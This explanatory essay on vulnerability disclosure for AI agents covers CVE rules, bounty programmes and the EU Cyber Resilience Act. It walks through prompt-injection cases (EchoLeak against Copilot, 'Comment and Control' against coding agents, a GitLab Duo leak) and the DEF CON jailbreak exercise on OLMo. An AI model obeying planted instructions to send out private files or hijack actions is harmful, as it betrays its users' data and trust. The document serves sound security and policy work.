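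A deadline pushes the vendor to act on the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days and then publishes even if the vendor has no fix. If the vendor ignores the researcher, or the same flaw affects several vendors, she can turn to a coordinator, often a national computer emergency team, which contacts the vendors and helps them publish together. The vendor then releases a patch to fix the flaw, with an advisory that lists the affected versions and what customers should do.

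Nobody in this process has to decide who was at fault. The software firm repairs the assistant because it maintains the code that let the file leak, even if the laboratory's model behaved worse than advertised or a criminal has already used the flaw. US federal courts generally don't let a victim use a later repair as proof that the company had been negligent.

The duty to repair is mostly a professional norm, and the people who have it can't always meet it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in widely used open-source software. It reports them privately to the maintainers and gives them time to issue a fix before it publishes details, according to Anthropic (2026). By Anthropic's count, maintainers had received 5,087 of these reports by 2 November 2026, acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. Some of the reports may be false alarms and others are presumably recent, so the 12% patched so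 far understates the share of real flaws that maintainers will eventually fix. But the workload is heavy. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the main public catalogue of security flaws, speakers described open-source projects with little money or staff taking on much of the extra work. Maintainers know the code best, which is a good reason to make them responsible for repairs, but this is hard on volunteers whose code large companies use for free.

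### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

Each flaw in the CVE catalogue has an identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. Participation is voluntary, and an identifier does not assign blame or require anyone to fix the flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers, and many of them are companies that do so for flaws in their own products.

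The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A weakness that lets someone make a hospital's AI assistant email patient files to strangers would meet both parts.

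The CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor itself, gets the first chance to issue the identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, another CNA must issue the identifier within 72 hours. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must use a dispute procedure. A researcher who follows disclosure norms by keeping a disputed flaw secret is therefore in a weaker position than one who has published it.

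Letting vendors judge their own products is a conflict of interest, and the rules only partly limit it. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that its product is vulnerable, but there is no matching rule for denials. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should issue the identifier. A CNA must also offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict publication, or it loses its right of first refusal. So a company can't use a secrecy clause in its bounty programme to keep a flaw out of the catalogue.

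AI developers are now joining this system. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is designed for AI companies as finders of flaws, and it mainly addresses the possibility that they will find more than the existing process can handle. How developers should record weaknesses in their own models is a separate problem.

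### Can a model have a vulnerability?

A model's tendency to obey planted text could still get a CVE record even though no single faulty line of code causes it and the developer may never remove it completely. Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority can't refuse an identifier merely because the technology is AI, and it should issue one whether or not a fix exists.

Prompt injection also has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry in *CWE-1427*. Unlike a CVE record, the entry doesn't describe an occurrence of the mistake in a particular product, so it doesn't settle whether the model or the application has the flaw. According to its guidance, another entry may suit indirect prompt injection better, because the underlying mistake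 may be trusting a third party's text. The integrator usually makes that mistake, since it chooses what the agent reads.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against issuing CVE records for models. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help anyone fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. A record stating that attackers can fool a certain model would be true of every other model too, and customers would have no fix to install. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that runs a malicious command as designed, where the fault is in the application that passed the command on. It allows one possible exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify the bad file.

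NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it releases its own models, although it also maintains frameworks that would get the records instead. Specialists without that interest lean the same way. According to the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

The argument is convincing when applied to the tendency of all models to obey planted text. The database comparison is weaker, because programmers can prevent SQL injection but, as David C pointed out, cannot prevent prompt injection. The argument also overlooks regressions. If a new version of a model obeys planted text ten times as often as the old one, the problem is specific to that version, and customers can go back to the old one. An identifier and an advisory would both help them.

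The CVE Program's rule for components of every kind gives a better way to decide. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions, each gets its own identifier if the functions can be used securely, and they all share one if not. If the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is unsure whether a secure way exists, it should issue separate identifiers.

Integrators can make wallet agents reasonably secure by limiting payments in code. A wallet agent without such limits would therefore have its own vulnerability, which its integrator would have to fix. General browsing agents are harder to restrict. If there is no secure way to build one on today's models, a single vulnerability record for the underlying weakness would make more sense than a separate record for each agent.

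Under the rules, evading a detection method known to be imperfect shouldn't count as a vulnerability in itself, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective. A new phrase that gets past an injection classifier wouldn't receive a CVE identifier on that ground alone, but a way to make the agent send out private files would. For example, one CVE record that CIRCL reproduces describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions, so customers who run GitLab themselves know which update they need.

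### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by reading its user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let a stranger send an employee one email and later receive confidential material from that employee's files, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft was the integrator because it had connected OpenAI's models to its customers' mail and documents.

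*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the private report to January 2025, early repair work to April and the full fix to May, relying mainly on Aim Labs' own account. Microsoft's CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, is consistent with this. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim Labs went public. *EchoLeak* calls the fixes "emergency patches", but the work took about four months. Aim Labs stayed silent throughout, which is probably one reason nobody was harmed.

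Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Both judged that an attacker needed no account and no help from the user. Microsoft's score was higher because it judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data as well as expose it, while the government's analysts judged that the attack stayed within that component and could only expose data.

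Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft made the repair on its own servers. Microsoft thanked Aim Labs for the report, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral still present EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a working product, a description that fits only the researchers' own demonstration. The AI Incident Database would normally file such a flaw as an issue rather than an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, traces the database partly to the CVE model. The OECD's monitor can be less strict. Its *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source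 Code and Confidential Data* classifies a researchers' demonstration against GitLab's coding assistant as an incident.

The attack had to get past a filter for planted instructions and then past several ordinary restrictions on what Copilot could show and load. Microsoft's known changes are to these kinds of protections around the model. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. The CVE record lists Copilot as the only affected product and doesn't mention OpenAI. Microsoft could therefore close this route without waiting for a model that never follows outsiders' instructions, although another route may exist.

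Publishing a record of a flaw can inform customers even when they can do nothing about it. Microsoft gives transparency as the purpose of *CVE-2026-42824*, its advisory on a later Copilot flaw that it had also already repaired. A hospital that uses Copilot can learn from the EchoLeak record that its files were at risk, but not when the exposure began or ended, because the description is a single sentence with no version numbers or repair date.

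### Bounties without a public record

Other companies have fixed similar flaws, or paid the people who reported them, with less publicity. In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, assisted by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack he named "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Strangers could take over these agents by leaving text in a software project. All three companies paid Guan bounties, but they had not issued CVE records or public advisories for the flaws when he published.

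Anthropic warns in its documentation that the review tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and that customers should use it only on contributions they trust. This gives some grounds for not treating the weakness as a vulnerability, because under the CVE rules a CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting isn't one. But default settings that allow direct exploitation should normally count as vulnerabilities, and a warning in the documentation helps only customers who read it. People also use a security review tool largely because they don't fully trust the code that others send them.

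The case for a public record was, if anything, stronger here than for EchoLeak. Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone at once, but the coding agents run inside each customer's own project, with permissions and passwords the customer supplies, so customers may have to change their settings or update the tool. The CVE rules recommend publication when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk.

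In April 2026, researchers at OX Security reported that the design of the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, let attackers run commands on computers where developers had used it carelessly. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and left the safeguards to the developers who build on the protocol. Several products built on it received their own CVE records. Under the CVE rule on components, separate records are correct if developers have a practical way to use the protocol securely. But if most developers use it insecurely, making the protocol's defaults safer would probably take less work than repairing every product separately.

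The CVE rules already tie identifiers to separate repairs. Two messages that exploit the same missing payment limit share one identifier, because a single limit would stop both. This addresses companies' reasonable worry about swamping the catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast by the analyst Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. If every phrase that successfully manipulated an AI system received its own identifier, the total would be far higher and the records would be useless.

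Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, and a separate policy covers reports about its own products. Because Anthropic publishes other people's flaws once they have had time to fix them, silence about flaws in its own agents is harder to defend, and it should expect researchers to ask for the same treatment of those agents.

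### What bounty programmes pay for

A company's bug bounty rules show what it regards as a flaw. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded most cases of getting a model to say something it shouldn't, saying that these aren't discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. Google launched a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It pays for attacks that make Google's AI products take harmful actions or leak private data, including by indirect prompt injection, but asks people to report objectionable output through the product instead.

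Google's distinction suits prompt injection well. If an injected prompt can make an assistant forward a user's mailbox, the assistant has a flaw, whatever the prompt's wording. The finder also doesn't have to prove whether the model or the surrounding software failed. But a bounty only pays for a private report, so other integrators with the same design learn nothing from it unless the company also publishes an advisory.

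### Reporting a tendency instead of a bug

Some weaknesses are only a matter of a model failing more often than its developer led people to expect. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, tested a way to report these at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A *flaw* meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so the organisers first had to describe what OLMo was supposed to do. A panel then judged whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with that description, and paid out $7,400 in total.

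The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the hacker had shown one example of a known failure, when the panel wanted evidence of a systematic one. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for a striking single example and $500 for a general failure. Hackers then mass-produced single prompts that got the model to ignore its safety rules, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer who had been annoyed by the higher standard later met it several times and earned $2,350 in total.

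To apply the method to prompt injection, developers would have to publish a claim that somebody can test. Suppose a developer states that its model follows at most 2% of planted instructions in email. A researcher runs 200 varied attempts, and 20 succeed. If the claim were true, she would expect about four successes and would almost never get 20 by luck. She therefore has a flaw to report, even though no line of code is wrong. The developer could still object that she had chosen unusually effective messages. The DEF CON organisers reduced a related problem by logging every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures.

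This standard would be too demanding for an integrator's product. If one email makes the hospital's assistant send a patient's file to a stranger, the software firm should block that route without waiting for a success rate, because a single demonstration proves that the assistant can do it. Success rates are more useful for judging the model itself.

The event also showed how hard it can be to trace a flaw to its source. OLMo worked with a second model, WildGuard, which was meant to catch harmful requests. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the two models more permissively than expected, which made the safeguards easier to bypass. Participants couldn't see this and may have blamed OLMo for a mistake in the integration. Outside researchers who attack a commercial agent have the same difficulty, so it would help if developers and integrators agreed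 to forward misdirected reports to each other. The CVE rules already include a similar requirement. A vendor that is a CNA must notify the supplier of a faulty component and, if that supplier is also a CNA, let it issue the identifier first.

McGregor and colleagues recommend recording flaws in a public database like the government's vulnerability database. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted would probably be sympathetic, since they ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance for AI security. The DEF CON test is only limited evidence that such a system would work for agents, because OLMo had no wallet or mailbox for attackers to exploit and most participants attacked its content filter.

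### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made part of this voluntary practice law. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

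The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" is a good description of a model's tendency to obey planted text, so a company would struggle to argue that it had nothing to report because its code had no errors. But the duty to report applies only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability on a system without its owner's permission. EchoLeak and Guan's tests wouldn't have met this requirement.

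The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If a firm sells a phone app with a wallet agent built on a rented model, the firm is the manufacturer of the app and must report a theft by prompt injection. The rented model, which runs on its developer's servers, is probably not part of the app, because the Act includes remote processing only if the manufacturer, or someone under its responsibility, designed it. A developer that sells its own assistant as an app is the manufacturer of that assistant. If it sells a model for others to download and build into their products, it is the manufacturer of a component, and it and the product's manufacturer may both have to report the same attack. A free model released outside any commercial activity has no manufacturer under the Act, so the duty to disclose and fix the weakness falls on the company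 that builds the model into its product.

A service with no app or other product of its own mostly falls outside the Act, which could exclude a bot like Bankrbot that takes its orders from posts on X. Meta's support assistant is more likely to be covered, because it served users of the Instagram app. If the duty had applied in May 2026 and the assistant had counted as part of the app, Meta would have had until 1 June to send its first warning about the hijackings it discovered on 31 May. It wouldn't have had to report anything during the preceding six weeks, because the deadlines run from the day a company learns of an attack. A company with poor logs may learn of attacks late or never.

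The duty to repair begins later, on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, run a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about flaws once a security update is available. An integrator that finds a flaw in a component will have to report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. For products within the Act's scope, these duties will make it much harder for a company to pay a researcher and repair an agent without disclosing the flaw.
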